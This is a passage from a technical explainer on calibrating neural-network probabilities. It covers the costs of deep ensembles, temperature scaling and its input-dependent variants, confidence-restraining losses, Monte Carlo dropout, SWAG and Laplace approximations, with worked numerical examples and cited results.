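Ensemble members can also make predictions in parallel. With one member on each of five chips, a five-member ensemble can answer in the time its slowest member takes, while a single busy chip may need five times as long as for one network. Ensembles are unusually easy to split up because the members exchange nothing until their outputs are averaged. Splitting one large network over five chips is harder, since the chips must pass intermediate results back and forth.

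Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, call deep ensembles impractical for real-time systems, high-throughput screening and large models. For real-time systems, the claim is most convincing when the device has only one chip. A car with room for five chips could run a five-member ensemble in parallel, but it would need more hardware and power.

### Tuning

Developers rarely get a good network from one training run, because the result depends on the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and when training stops. They try several settings and compare the results on held-out data.

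Suppose a developer wants a five-member ensemble and has ten hyperparameter settings to try. The common practice is to tune a single network, which takes ten training runs. The best run supplies the first member, and four more runs with the same setting and new seeds supply the others, for a total of 14. That is 40% more than the ten runs needed for a single tuned network. Training a full ensemble at each setting would take 50 runs.

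Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, asked whether tuning the ensemble jointly is worth the extra compute. It could be, because the best setting for one network may not be the best for five. Disagreement between members can make up for their individual weakness, so a setting that lets each member overfit slightly might make every member worse but the ensemble better.

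In tests on image, graph, tabular and text classification, choosing settings for the whole ensemble generally matched or improved on choosing them for single networks, though the size of the effect varied a lot. The clearest benefits came from choosing the stopping time and the temperature this way. Weight decay, the only one of the three settings that would require the 50 runs, had mixed effects, mostly on calibration.

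The two more useful choices, when to stop training and what temperature to use, also add almost no compute. If the five members train side by side, the developer can average their predictions on held-out data at regular intervals, stop all of them when the averaged predictions no longer improve, and then fit one temperature for the whole ensemble. Fourteen runs therefore seem to give most of the benefit.

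Testing an ensemble of five networks fairly requires examples that no member has trained on, so all five must hold out the same examples, which leaves less data for training. If each member holds out a different part of the data, most members train on each example and the members differ more, but no examples remain for testing them together. Fredsgaard and Schmidt propose a compromise in which the held-out sets partly overlap.

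Developers can also use the networks from the other nine tuning runs. Fredsgaard and Schmidt describe an approach by Jin and Wu, who built ensembles from networks saved while tuning the learning rate. Such an ensemble could need no training beyond the original ten runs. However, its members would not have been trained on the held-out data, whereas developers often retrain a tuned network on all their data.

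### Why people stop at about five

Every member costs the same, but each one helps less than the one before. Under the (1 − 1/M) rule for the Brier score, the returns are as follows:

| Members | Share of the largest possible gain | Added by the last member |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50 points |
| 3 | 67% | 17 points |
| 4 | 75% | 8 points |
| 5 | 80% | 5 points |
| 10 | 90% | 1 point |
| 50 | 98% | 0.04 points |

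The fifth member adds a tenth of the improvement that the second did. Going from five members to ten doubles the compute needed to train and run the ensemble and the space needed to store it, but adds only ten percentage points of the total possible gain. Ovadia and colleagues tried up to 50 members and found that the results kept improving, but that five gave most of the gain. The percentages are the same under dataset shift, but the members disagree more, so the total gain is larger and a sixth or seventh member helps more than it would on familiar data.

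### Which cost matters where

Training happens once, but every use of the network requires a prediction, so predictions can eventually take more computation in total than training. Ovadia and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for 90 passes through ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, so the network processed about 115 million images. Training on an image takes roughly three times as much computation as making a prediction for it, because the computer must also work backwards through the network to find out how to change the weights. Training therefore takes about as much computation as 350 million predictions.

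A web service that classifies ten million images a day would reach that number in five weeks. After that, most of its bill comes from making predictions, and an ensemble of five networks multiplies that cost by five for as long as the service runs. Running the networks in parallel on more chips avoids the added delay but doesn't reduce the cost.

A hospital scanner that produces 300 images a day would need more than 3,000 years to reach the same number. Five predictions per scan take little compute at that volume, and a second's delay hardly matters if a doctor then spends minutes on the image. The hospital is more likely to be short of labelled scans, which makes it harder to set some aside for tuning.

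On a phone, the limits are memory, battery and delay. The developer can spread the cost of training over millions of users, but each phone has to store the members and use its own battery to run them. Monte Carlo dropout would solve the storage problem but not the battery use or delay, whereas temperature scaling adds almost nothing to any of the three.

### Frontier models

The companies that build the largest AI models face all of these costs at once. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. Epoch AI calculated the cost in two ways, from rental prices and from the price of hardware and power, and got the same figure. The chip-hour estimate is less certain because it relies on vague public statements by xAI.

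Training an ensemble of five models like Grok 4 would take 1.2 billion chip-hours and 1,550 gigawatt-hours, and cost about $2.5 billion. With 100,000 chips, one run would last about 100 days and five in a row about 17 months. Training all five at once would take 500,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, or 86 million to 396 million chip-hours, so Grok 4's roughly 240 million is not unusual.

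Some leading models need much less computation than Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations, as the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). At Grok 4's cost per operation, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $100 million, so an ensemble of five models trained at that limit would cost about as much as one Grok 4.

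The conversion to dollars is rough. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide the number of operations by a chip's actual speed to get chip-hours, then multiply by the hourly price. If chips run at a quarter of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour, both within the ranges they assume, 10²⁶ operations cost about $225 million, and five ensemble members would cost about $1.1 billion.

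Still, an ensemble would multiply only the cost of the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Training four more copies of each released model would have added about $2 billion, or 40%. Final runs took a larger share at two smaller Chinese companies, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, so five-member ensembles would have added roughly 50% and 90% to their spending.

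A 40% increase is expensive but possible. The stronger objection is that the same compute could train a better model. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a company that trained five members of this year's design would use about as much compute as next year's single model. Averaging would improve the probabilities and correct some mistakes, but it would not add skills that all the members lack, whereas a larger model might. Researchers have tested separately, on smaller networks, which option gives better calibration for the same budget.

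Running the ensemble is harder to justify than training it. Every answer would take five times the computation, so a company could serve only a fifth as many answers with the same chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

It could also spend the extra computation on running one model for longer. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it until the institute allowed at least 30 million tokens. An ensemble of five sharing that budget would have 6 million tokens per member. The test measured task completion, not calibration, but longer runs and ensembles use the same chips.

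Falling prices do not much change how an ensemble compares with a single model. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, running five copies of a model costs as much after seven or eight months as running one copy did before, but by then the same money buys a much better single model. Training five members costs five times as much as training one unless they share part of the work, for instance by starting from one pretrained network and repeating only a short final stage, and even then the ensemble has to make five predictions for each input.

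## The case for recalibrating one network with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a trained network's confidence without changing its weights. If a network is overconfident by a similar amount on most inputs, one correction should remove most of the miscalibration, making it unnecessary to train four more networks to get calibrated probabilities. Guo and colleagues made this case in 2017 by investigating what makes networks overconfident and then comparing ways to correct it.

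### How networks became overconfident

In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues later found that this no longer held. On CIFAR-100 they compared LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet. LeNet got 45% of the test images wrong and had an ECE of 4.9%. The ResNet got only 28% wrong, but its ECE was 16.5%.

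Guo and colleagues then varied the design and training of such networks. ResNets with more layers, or with more filters in each layer, made fewer errors but had a much higher ECE. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers to speed up training, raised the ECE of a six-layer network while slightly improving its accuracy. As they increased weight decay in a 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Developers were using less weight decay at the time, and the best ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth as much as earlier ones. Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim that any of these changes causes miscalibration.

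Their explanation starts from the training loss. Once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can still lower its NLL by becoming more confident. Suppose it gives an image the logits 4, 1 and 0, and the first class is right. The probability of that class is 0.94 and the loss is 0.07. Doubling all three logits raises the probability to 0.997 and cuts the loss to 0.003. Doubling lowers the loss on nearly all training images, because the top class is nearly always right. On new images the top class is sometimes wrong. If the second class in this example were the true one, doubling the logits would raise the loss from 3.1 to 6.0.

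The NLL on test images can therefore rise while accuracy still improves. Guo and colleagues saw this in a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. When they cut the learning rate to a tenth after 250 passes through the data, test error and test NLL both dropped immediately. The NLL then rose again while the error fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping at the lowest NLL would have given better probabilities but a less accurate classifier. With temperature scaling, one can train for accuracy and correct the probabilities afterward.

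The link between size and overconfidence is less general than it looked in 2017. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) points to theoretical results on logistic regression in which calibration does not steadily worsen as parameters are added. Some newer designs also need little correction. *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (Tomani, Waseda and colleagues, 2023) reports an average ECE over clean and corrupted ImageNet pictures of 3.8% for ViT-B, a vision transformer first trained on a larger image collection, compared with 10.5% to 30.5% for three older designs.

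### Dividing the logits by one number

With a temperature T, which must be positive, the softmax formula becomes:

probability of class k = exp(zₖ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + …)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Higher temperatures spread the probability more evenly over the classes, and lower ones concentrate it on the top class. The fitted T is the one that gives the lowest NLL on the held-out data.

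Suppose a network gives the logits 4, 1 and 0 to each of 100 held-out images, and 74 of the images belong to the first class, 16 to the second and 10 to the third.

| T | First class | Second class | Third class | Average NLL on the 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.78 |

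The NLL is lowest just below T = 2, where the probabilities match how often each class occurs. A real held-out set contains many different combinations of logits, so a single T can match the frequencies only on average.

Dividing the logits by a positive temperature never changes which one is largest, so the predicted class stays the same. Guo and colleagues tested 19 network-dataset pairs, and scaling did not change the error rate in any of them.

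Fitting T also takes very little compute. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the NLL is a convex function of 1/T, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. Guo and colleagues needed about ten steps, which took a fraction of a second. However, if the network classifies every held-out example correctly, lowering T always lowers the NLL, and the fit pushes the predictions towards complete certainty. With a small held-out set, the perfect accuracy may be luck, and the correction would then make overconfidence worse. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at 1 or above, or smoothing the labels slightly.

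The ECE results, in percent, include two richer methods that Guo and colleagues tried alongside temperature scaling:

| Dataset and network | Before | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 |
| Bird photographs, ResNet-50 | 9.19 | 1.85 | 3.00 | 21.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 2.23 | did not converge |
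| 20 News (articles by topic) | 8.02 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.10 |
| Reuters (articles by topic) | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 |

Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error on the image datasets and about half on 20 News. It did not help on Reuters, where the network was already well calibrated.

Temperature scaling lowered the NLL on CIFAR-100 from 1.50 to 1.04, a large gain, because that network was badly overconfident. On ImageNet, the NLL fell only from 0.896 to 0.866, or 3%. The five-network ensemble of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cut the ImageNet NLL by 16%. They used a different network, so the comparison is rough, but a gap in this direction is expected because averaging corrects some wrong answers, which temperature scaling cannot do.

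### Why more numbers did not help at first

It seems odd that a single temperature is enough to recalibrate a network with 1,000 classes. Matrix scaling multiplies the vector of logits by a full matrix and adds an offset to each class, so it can learn, for example, that the network confuses two particular species of bird. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset but doesn't model interactions between classes. Both include temperature scaling as a special case, so they can always fit the held-out data at least as well.

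On test data, matrix scaling did far worse when there were many classes. It has K² + K parameters for K classes, or 10,100 for CIFAR-100, and Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 held-out images to fit them. It overfitted those images, and the ResNet's error rate on CIFAR-100 rose from 28% to 39%. Vector scaling was safer but gained little, since the multipliers it learned were nearly equal for all classes. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration of these networks was essentially one-dimensional.

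Mattei and Loureiro add a theoretical reason to prefer a single temperature. They prove that, among all methods that apply a matrix and an offset to the logits, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes a predicted class. A more flexible correction with the same guarantee therefore has to be nonlinear. They also collect two older results. Raising T always raises the entropy of a prediction, unless the logits are all equal. And among all probability distributions with a given entropy, the scaled prediction is the closest to the original one, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

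The guarantee on entropy covers one prediction at a time. A language model generates text one token at a time, and applying a temperature at each step can have the opposite effect on the entropy of the whole text. Mattei and Loureiro construct a model that writes two words. The first word has two almost equally likely options. After one, the second word is nearly certain, and after the other, it is highly uncertain. Lowering the temperature can favour the option that leaves the second word uncertain, making the whole text less predictable.

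A single temperature is not always the best possible correction. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple counterexample with two classes whose measurements follow normal distributions with different spreads. An extreme measurement in either direction is then more likely to come from the class with the wider spread. Even for a plain logistic regression, the right correction depends on both the logit and its square, which no temperature can reproduce.

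To control the overfitting, they apply temperature scaling first and then fit the extra multipliers, offsets and interactions, with a penalty on each group of parameters. The penalties weaken as the held-out data grow, so the result moves from near temperature scaling with few examples toward full matrix scaling with many. They report substantial gains over the three older methods. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) tested dozens of correction methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. They judged each method by how much it improved a proper score, because ECE comparisons depend too much on how predictions are grouped. Smooth corrections beat those that sort predictions into bins, and problems with many classes needed methods designed for them.

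So the richer methods tested in 2017 failed partly because of how people fitted them. Mattei and Loureiro still recommend temperature scaling for very accurate classifiers, where a method that can change the predicted class can lower accuracy more than it can raise it. They consider it an open question why such a simple method works so well.

### The limit of a single number

Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same temperature T, so it cannot distinguish between inputs that produce the same logits. Suppose a network trained on animals gives the logits 4, 1 and 0 to both a clear photograph of a cat and a picture of a house number. At T = 2, its confidence in "cat" falls from 0.94 to 0.74 for both. That may be right for photographs like the first, but no confidence in "cat" is justified for the house number.

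The fitted temperature is also specific to the data used to fit it. If fog cuts the network's accuracy from 74% to 50%, the network needs a higher temperature, but finding that temperature takes labelled foggy images, which the developer usually does not have. Tomani and colleagues cite earlier tests in which the calibration of networks corrected this way was up to ten times worse on shifted data than on familiar data.

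Averaging hides calibration errors on familiar data too. A network may be 90% confident about both cats and dogs, but right about 80% of the cats and 96% of the dogs. Raising T lowers its confidence on both, which improves calibration on the cats but worsens it on the dogs. The labels can also cause errors. If six people in ten call a blurry animal a cat, the dataset usually records just "cat", and fitting T to that label favors high confidence in a case on which people disagree. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) examines this problem by fitting T to single labels and then comparing the probabilities with the spread of labels that people gave.

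### A temperature for each input

One response is to calculate a separate T for each input. Dividing the logits by a positive number still preserves the predicted class, and the network's confidence can now fall further on unusual inputs than on ordinary ones. This requires a way to choose T for each input.

Tomani and colleagues use the distance from the training data. When the network processes an image, each layer produces a list of numbers, called features. For several layers, they find the distance from the image's features to those of its k-th nearest training example, with k set to 50 for CIFAR-10. The temperature is a weighted sum of these distances plus a constant:

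T(x) = w₀ + w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + …

The distances at the different layers are s₁, s₂, and so on. They fit the weights on ordinary held-out data, with no shifted images, and require them to be positive so that a greater distance can only reduce confidence. They then apply a standard method such as temperature scaling. They call this density-aware calibration, since a large distance means that few training examples lie nearby. The fitted weights concentrated on a few hidden layers and never on the logits, which suggests that much of the evidence that an input is unfamiliar is lost by the last layer. The method needs access to the network's internal features and a stored set of training features to search. For ImageNet, 1% of the training images (roughly 13,000) was enough.

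Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, need only the logits. Their signal is the energy:

F = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The logits 4, 1 and 0 give an energy of −4.1. Adding 10 to each lowers the energy to −14.1 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because a constant added to every logit cancels out in the softmax. The energy therefore contains information that the probabilities lack, and it tends to be lower for familiar inputs and correct predictions. Kim and Kwon fit one normal curve to the energies of correctly classified examples and another to those of misclassified ones. They start from the ordinary temperature, then lower it for inputs whose energy is typical of correct predictions and raise it for those whose energy is typical of errors.

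Both groups averaged the ECE, in percent, over clean images and five levels of corruption:

| Data and network | Method | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Input-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Density-aware | 19.27 | 4.96 | 4.49 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | Density-aware | 34.41 | 11.54 | 6.49 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-169 | Density-aware | 13.28 | 6.59 | 4.81 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | Density-aware | 3.78 | 4.23 | 3.80 |
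| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-201 | Energy-based | 12.90 | 9.30 | 4.47 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-201 | Energy-based | 22.79 | 11.21 | 5.94 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-201 | Energy-based | 6.99 | 5.49 | 4.92 |

The density-aware method's gains over a single temperature range from large to slight. For the vision transformer, temperature scaling made calibration worse, and the density-aware method only reversed the damage. Researchers have since applied the idea to other tasks. For example, *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) adjusts the temperature in this way for 3D object detectors.

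Kim and Kwon fitted their energy-based method on some unrelated images, such as 100 house numbers for CIFAR-10, as well as held-out images of the known classes, but the temperature scaling they compared it with was fitted without the unrelated images. Roschewitz and colleagues removed this difference by adding photographs of textures to the held-out data of every method, about one for every ten ordinary images, and labelling each as equally likely to belong to any class. Plain temperature scaling with these images did at least as well as the energy-based method on their eight datasets, and they found no significant difference between methods once all of them were fitted with unrelated images. The density-aware method gave a clear gain on mammograms, little effect on many datasets and some losses on tissue slides.

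A single temperature applies to every input, so including unrelated images when fitting it lowers the network's confidence on familiar images too. In the example of the 100 images, adding ten unrelated images with the same logits (4, 1 and 0) and a label of one third for each class raises the best T from about 2.0 to 2.2. Confidence in the first class falls from 0.74 to 0.70 for every image, although the network is still right about 74% of the familiar ones. Lower confidence helps when the data have shifted and the network is overconfident, but hurts when the data have not shifted. Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off on five of their eight datasets.

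### Losses that restrain confidence

Another approach is to prevent overconfidence during training. With cross-entropy, more confidence in the right class always lowers the loss. Three common changes to the loss weaken or remove that incentive.

Label smoothing takes a small share λ of each label's probability away from the true class and spreads it evenly over all classes. With two classes and λ = 0.05, the target for the true class is 0.975 instead of 1. The network reaches that target when the logits are about 3.7 apart, and moving them further apart raises the loss.

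Entropy regularisation subtracts a multiple α of the prediction's entropy from the loss, which slightly favours spread-out predictions. With the common value α = 0.1 and two classes, extra confidence keeps lowering the loss until the logits are about ten apart, which is a much looser limit.

Focal loss multiplies the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the true class:

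focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ · log p

Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the network gives the true class. With γ = 3, moving p from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the loss by only 0.0001, compared with 0.095 under cross-entropy, so training does little to push confident predictions further. The survey *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) gives a bound showing that lowering the focal loss also tends to raise the entropy of the predictions. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) found that networks trained with focal loss were already well calibrated and did best with temperature scaling on top.

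One drawback of focal loss is that it is not a proper scoring rule. If 70% of a set of identical-looking photographs show a dog and the rest a cat, the forecast with the lowest expected focal loss at γ = 3 gives dog a probability of about 0.56 instead of 0.70. Label smoothing at 5% lowers the best forecast only to 0.69. The bias towards caution is useful as long as it offsets the overconfidence from overfitting, but the two may differ in size.

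Roschewitz and colleagues compared these losses with cross-entropy in a study of 420 networks. Before any recalibration, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE under dataset shift on seven of the eight datasets, and neither method did so consistently alone. After recalibration, no special loss consistently beat cross-entropy, and they advise developers who plan to recalibrate not to bother with one.

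## The case for sampling from one network with Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout gets many predictions for each input from one network, whereas temperature scaling only rescales the network's single prediction. Monte Carlo dropout needs about as much training and storage as one network. If its predictions differed from one another in the same way as those of separately trained networks, there would be little reason to train the other four members of a five-network ensemble.

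### Leaving dropout on

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting. For each training example, it switches off each unit in the chosen layers with a fixed probability, the dropout rate, and scales up the outputs of the remaining units to keep the average signal the same. Any unit may be switched off, which discourages the network from memorising the training data through fragile combinations of units. At prediction time, developers normally turn dropout off and use all the units.

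Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on at test time. The network processes the same input k times, each time with a new random pattern of active units (a mask), and the prediction is the average of the k softmax outputs.

Suppose there are two classes and the logit of the second is fixed at zero. Two units contribute 2 and 1 to the logit of the first class. Without dropout the logit is 3, which gives the first class a probability of 0.95. With a dropout rate of one half, each contribution doubles when its unit stays on, and four masks are equally likely:

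| Units left on | Logit | Probability of the first class |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 0.998 |
| First only | 4 | 0.982 |
| Second only | 2 | 0.881 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |
| Average | 3 | 0.84 |

The average logit is still 3, but the average probability falls from 0.95 to 0.84, because lowering the logit from 3 to 0 removes much more probability than raising it to 6 adds. Averaging the members of a deep ensemble lowers confidence in a similar way. The entropy of the averaged prediction here is 0.44, of which 0.15 comes from disagreement between the masks.

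Even a layer of 50 units has about 10¹⁵ possible masks, far too many to try, so the average over a random sample of masks is only an estimate. In the example, single predictions have a standard deviation of 0.20, so an average of ten is typically off by 0.06 and an average of 100 by 0.02. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a study of two-class problems, used 200 passes and found no significant difference with 50 or 500.

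In regression, the prediction is the mean of the k outputs, and its variance is the variance of those outputs plus a constant for the noise in the data. Because that constant is the same for every input, the original method cannot model noise that varies between inputs. This is probably part of why it performed poorly in 2017 against networks that predicted their own variance.

### Why this resembles Bayesian averaging

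Computing the Bayesian average over weight settings is infeasible for a large network, so researchers often approximate it with variational inference. They pick a family of distributions over the weights that is easy to sample from, find the member closest to the posterior, and average over that instead. Gal and Ghahramani showed that dropout training approximately does this, using an unusual family of distributions.

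Let M be the trained weight matrix between two layers, with one column for each unit in the lower layer. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting its column to zero. A random mask therefore produces a random weight matrix:

W = M · diag(z), where each zⱼ is 0 with probability r and 1 otherwise

Here r is the dropout rate. In the two-unit example, M is the row (4, 2), with the doubling included in the weights, and W is equally likely to be (4, 2), (4, 0), (0, 2) or (0, 0). We write q for this distribution. The developer fixes r, and training adjusts M.

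The usual measure of how far q is from the posterior is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which one can rearrange into

KL(q, posterior) = average over q of −log p(data | W) + KL(q, prior) + constant

The constant does not depend on q, so it is enough to minimise the other two terms. The first is the NLL on the training data, averaged over all masks. An ordinary step of dropout training gives an unbiased estimate of that average by drawing one random mask per example. The second term is approximately a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which is weight decay. Training a network with dropout and weight decay therefore already approximately minimises the divergence. Averaging k passes then estimates the Bayesian average, with q in place of the posterior.

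The full proof covers networks of any depth with dropout before every layer of weights, and treats them as approximations to a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that assigns probabilities to functions directly. In practice, image classifiers usually apply dropout only before the last layer, as Gal and Ghahramani did in one experiment. The proof shows that training looks for the distribution closest to the posterior among those with q's form, but it does not show that q is close to the posterior.

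Gal and Ghahramani (2016) got encouraging results when they trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii and extended the predictions beyond the training period. With dropout off, a network confidently predicted a value that made no sense. With dropout on, the average prediction was just as wrong, but the predictions varied widely between passes. This variation kept growing away from the data in networks with ReLU units, whose output has no upper limit, and levelled off in networks with tanh units, whose output is bounded. The method's uncertainty estimates far from the data therefore depend on the type of unit, a design choice unrelated to the data.

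Monte Carlo dropout had a lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) than two earlier Bayesian methods on all ten regression datasets. On Boston housing it scored 2.46, compared with 2.57 and 2.90 for the other methods and 2.59 for the same network with a dropout rate of zero. Monte Carlo dropout also helped an agent explore while learning to collect rewards in a simulated world. The agent chose each action from a single random pass through the network, and it reached a given reward after 25 batches of training instead of 175. It stopped improving after about 1,000 batches because it was still making random moves.

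### Whether the spread shrinks as data accumulate

The agent's random moves illustrate an objection that Ian Osband, a researcher at DeepMind, had raised by 2016. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulate, but a developer sets the dropout rate by hand, and nothing makes the spread of the predictions fall too. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives a short proof. If every training example is copied the same number of times, the average loss of any set of weights stays the same, and so do the best weights. The dropout rate is also unchanged, so the whole distribution of predictions is the same whether the training set contains the data once or a thousand times.

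A true posterior can narrow as data accumulates. Suppose someone has no prior idea how often a coin lands heads. After five heads and five tails, her estimate has a standard deviation of 0.14, and after 500 of each it is 0.016. With dropout in the two-unit example, the logit is still 6, 4, 2 or 0 however many training examples produced the weights.

Osband and colleagues call their proof somewhat contrived, and it assumes fixed weight decay, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's derivation calls for weaker decay as the data grow. But weaker decay allows larger weights, which spread the predictions further at a fixed dropout rate, so this correction seems, if anything, to widen a spread that should shrink with more data.

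Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept the objection and answer it by learning the rate during training. With a fixed rate, a network can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, and then it no longer fits the data. If the rate can change, the divergence contains a further term that one could previously ignore as a constant. For a layer with K units and N training examples, the loss now includes

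−(K / N) · H(r), where H(r) = −r log r − (1 − r) log(1 − r)

H is largest at r = 0.5, so this term pushes the rate towards one half. The NLL on the training data usually pushes it towards zero, because noise makes the data harder to fit. The balance depends on N. With 1,000 units and 1,000 examples, this term is 0.37 higher per example at a rate of 0.1 than at a rate of 0.5. With 100,000 examples it is only 0.004 higher, so the NLL has more influence on the rate.

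Gradient-based training cannot adjust the probability of an on-or-off draw directly. Gal and colleagues therefore replace each draw with a number that is nearly always very close to 0 or 1 but changes smoothly with r:

sigmoid((log(r / (1 − r)) + log(u / (1 − u))) / 0.1)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and a result near 1 means the unit is off. With r = 0.2, u = 0.5 gives about 0.000001 and u = 0.9 gives 0.9997.

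In tests, the learned dropout rates fell as the training data grew. On points scattered around a straight line, the rates were near 0.5 in every layer with ten examples and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the spread of the predictions narrowed. On handwritten digits, the rates of the first two layers dropped to zero once there were enough images. In a large network that labels the pixels of street scenes, learned rates gave slightly better accuracy than a hand-tuned rate of 0.2 and also improved calibration. Learning the rates also avoids a search that would require training a large network many times.

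Osband and colleagues reply that learning the dropout rate improves the approximation in the limit of unlimited data, but does not guarantee how fast it improves or how far off it is with limited data. They prefer an ensemble in which each member trains on a slightly altered copy of the data and adds the output of its own random, untrained network to its predictions. Where there are data, the trained part compensates for the random part, so the members agree. Elsewhere, the random parts make their predictions differ. This method is exact Bayesian inference for linear models with normally distributed noise, but like a deep ensemble, it requires training several networks.

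### Staying near one solution

Learning the dropout rate changes how much the masks vary, but every mask still deletes columns from the same trained matrix. Fort and colleagues found that separately trained networks make more varied predictions than variants of one network. They also drew a two-dimensional map that places networks with similar predictions close together. On this map, the dropout variants clustered around the run they came from and never overlapped with another run.

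Gal and Ghahramani describe q as highly multimodal, meaning that its probability is concentrated in many separate places. That is true of the weights, since each mask gives a different matrix, but different matrices can make nearly the same predictions. It is therefore unclear whether the region around one solution is worth sampling, and dropout masks may be a poor way to explore it. Two other methods try to measure the region's shape.

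SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) estimates the shape of the loss valley from the training run. In *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) train a network normally, then continue with a constant, fairly high learning rate so that the weights keep moving around the valley instead of settling. They save the weights after every pass through the data and fit a normal distribution to them. If one weight took the values 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, its fitted distribution would have a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.02.

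Weights also move together, and treating them as independent would produce combinations that training never visited. A full table of how every pair of weights varies together is impossible, since a network with 25 million weights would need about 6 × 10¹⁴ entries. SWAG instead keeps the last K deviations from the running average, with K around 20, and draws a new network as follows:

new weights = average + (1/√2) · s · z₁ + (1/√(2(K − 1))) · D · z₂

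In this formula, s holds the standard deviation of each weight, D holds the K saved deviations, and z₁ and z₂ are random draws from a standard normal distribution. The method requires storing K + 2 copies of the weights, or about 2.2 gigabytes for ResNet-50 with K = 20, though these can be kept outside the chip's own memory. Networks with batch normalisation also need their statistics recomputed for each draw of the weights, which on ImageNet took a pass over 10% of the training images.

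With 30 draws, one SWAG run of a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 had an NLL of 0.660, compared with 0.692 for an ensemble of three ordinary networks and 0.648 for an ensemble of five. A single training run therefore came close to matching five. Maddox and colleagues warn that training moves the weights in only a few directions, so SWAG probably understates the variance in the others.

The Laplace approximation uses the curvature of the loss instead. Near a trained weight w\*, the total training loss, including weight decay, is roughly

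loss(w) = loss(w\*) + ½ h (w − w\*)²

The negative logarithm of a normal distribution's density has the same form, with variance 1/h, so a steep valley gives a narrow distribution and a flat one gives a wide one. If h is 100, the standard deviation is 0.10. Copying every training example roughly doubles h and reduces the standard deviation to 0.07. The Laplace approximation therefore becomes narrower when the data is duplicated, while the distribution from dropout with a fixed rate does not.

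For a whole network, h becomes a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column per weight, which is again too large to store. One solution, K-FAC, approximates each layer's part of the matrix with two much smaller matrices. Another treats only the last layer's weights as random, so the rest of the network has to run only once per input. *Laplace Redux* (2021) argues that such versions match other approximations to the posterior, typically with much less computation, and notes that one can add them to a network somebody else has already trained.

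### How many networks each method is worth

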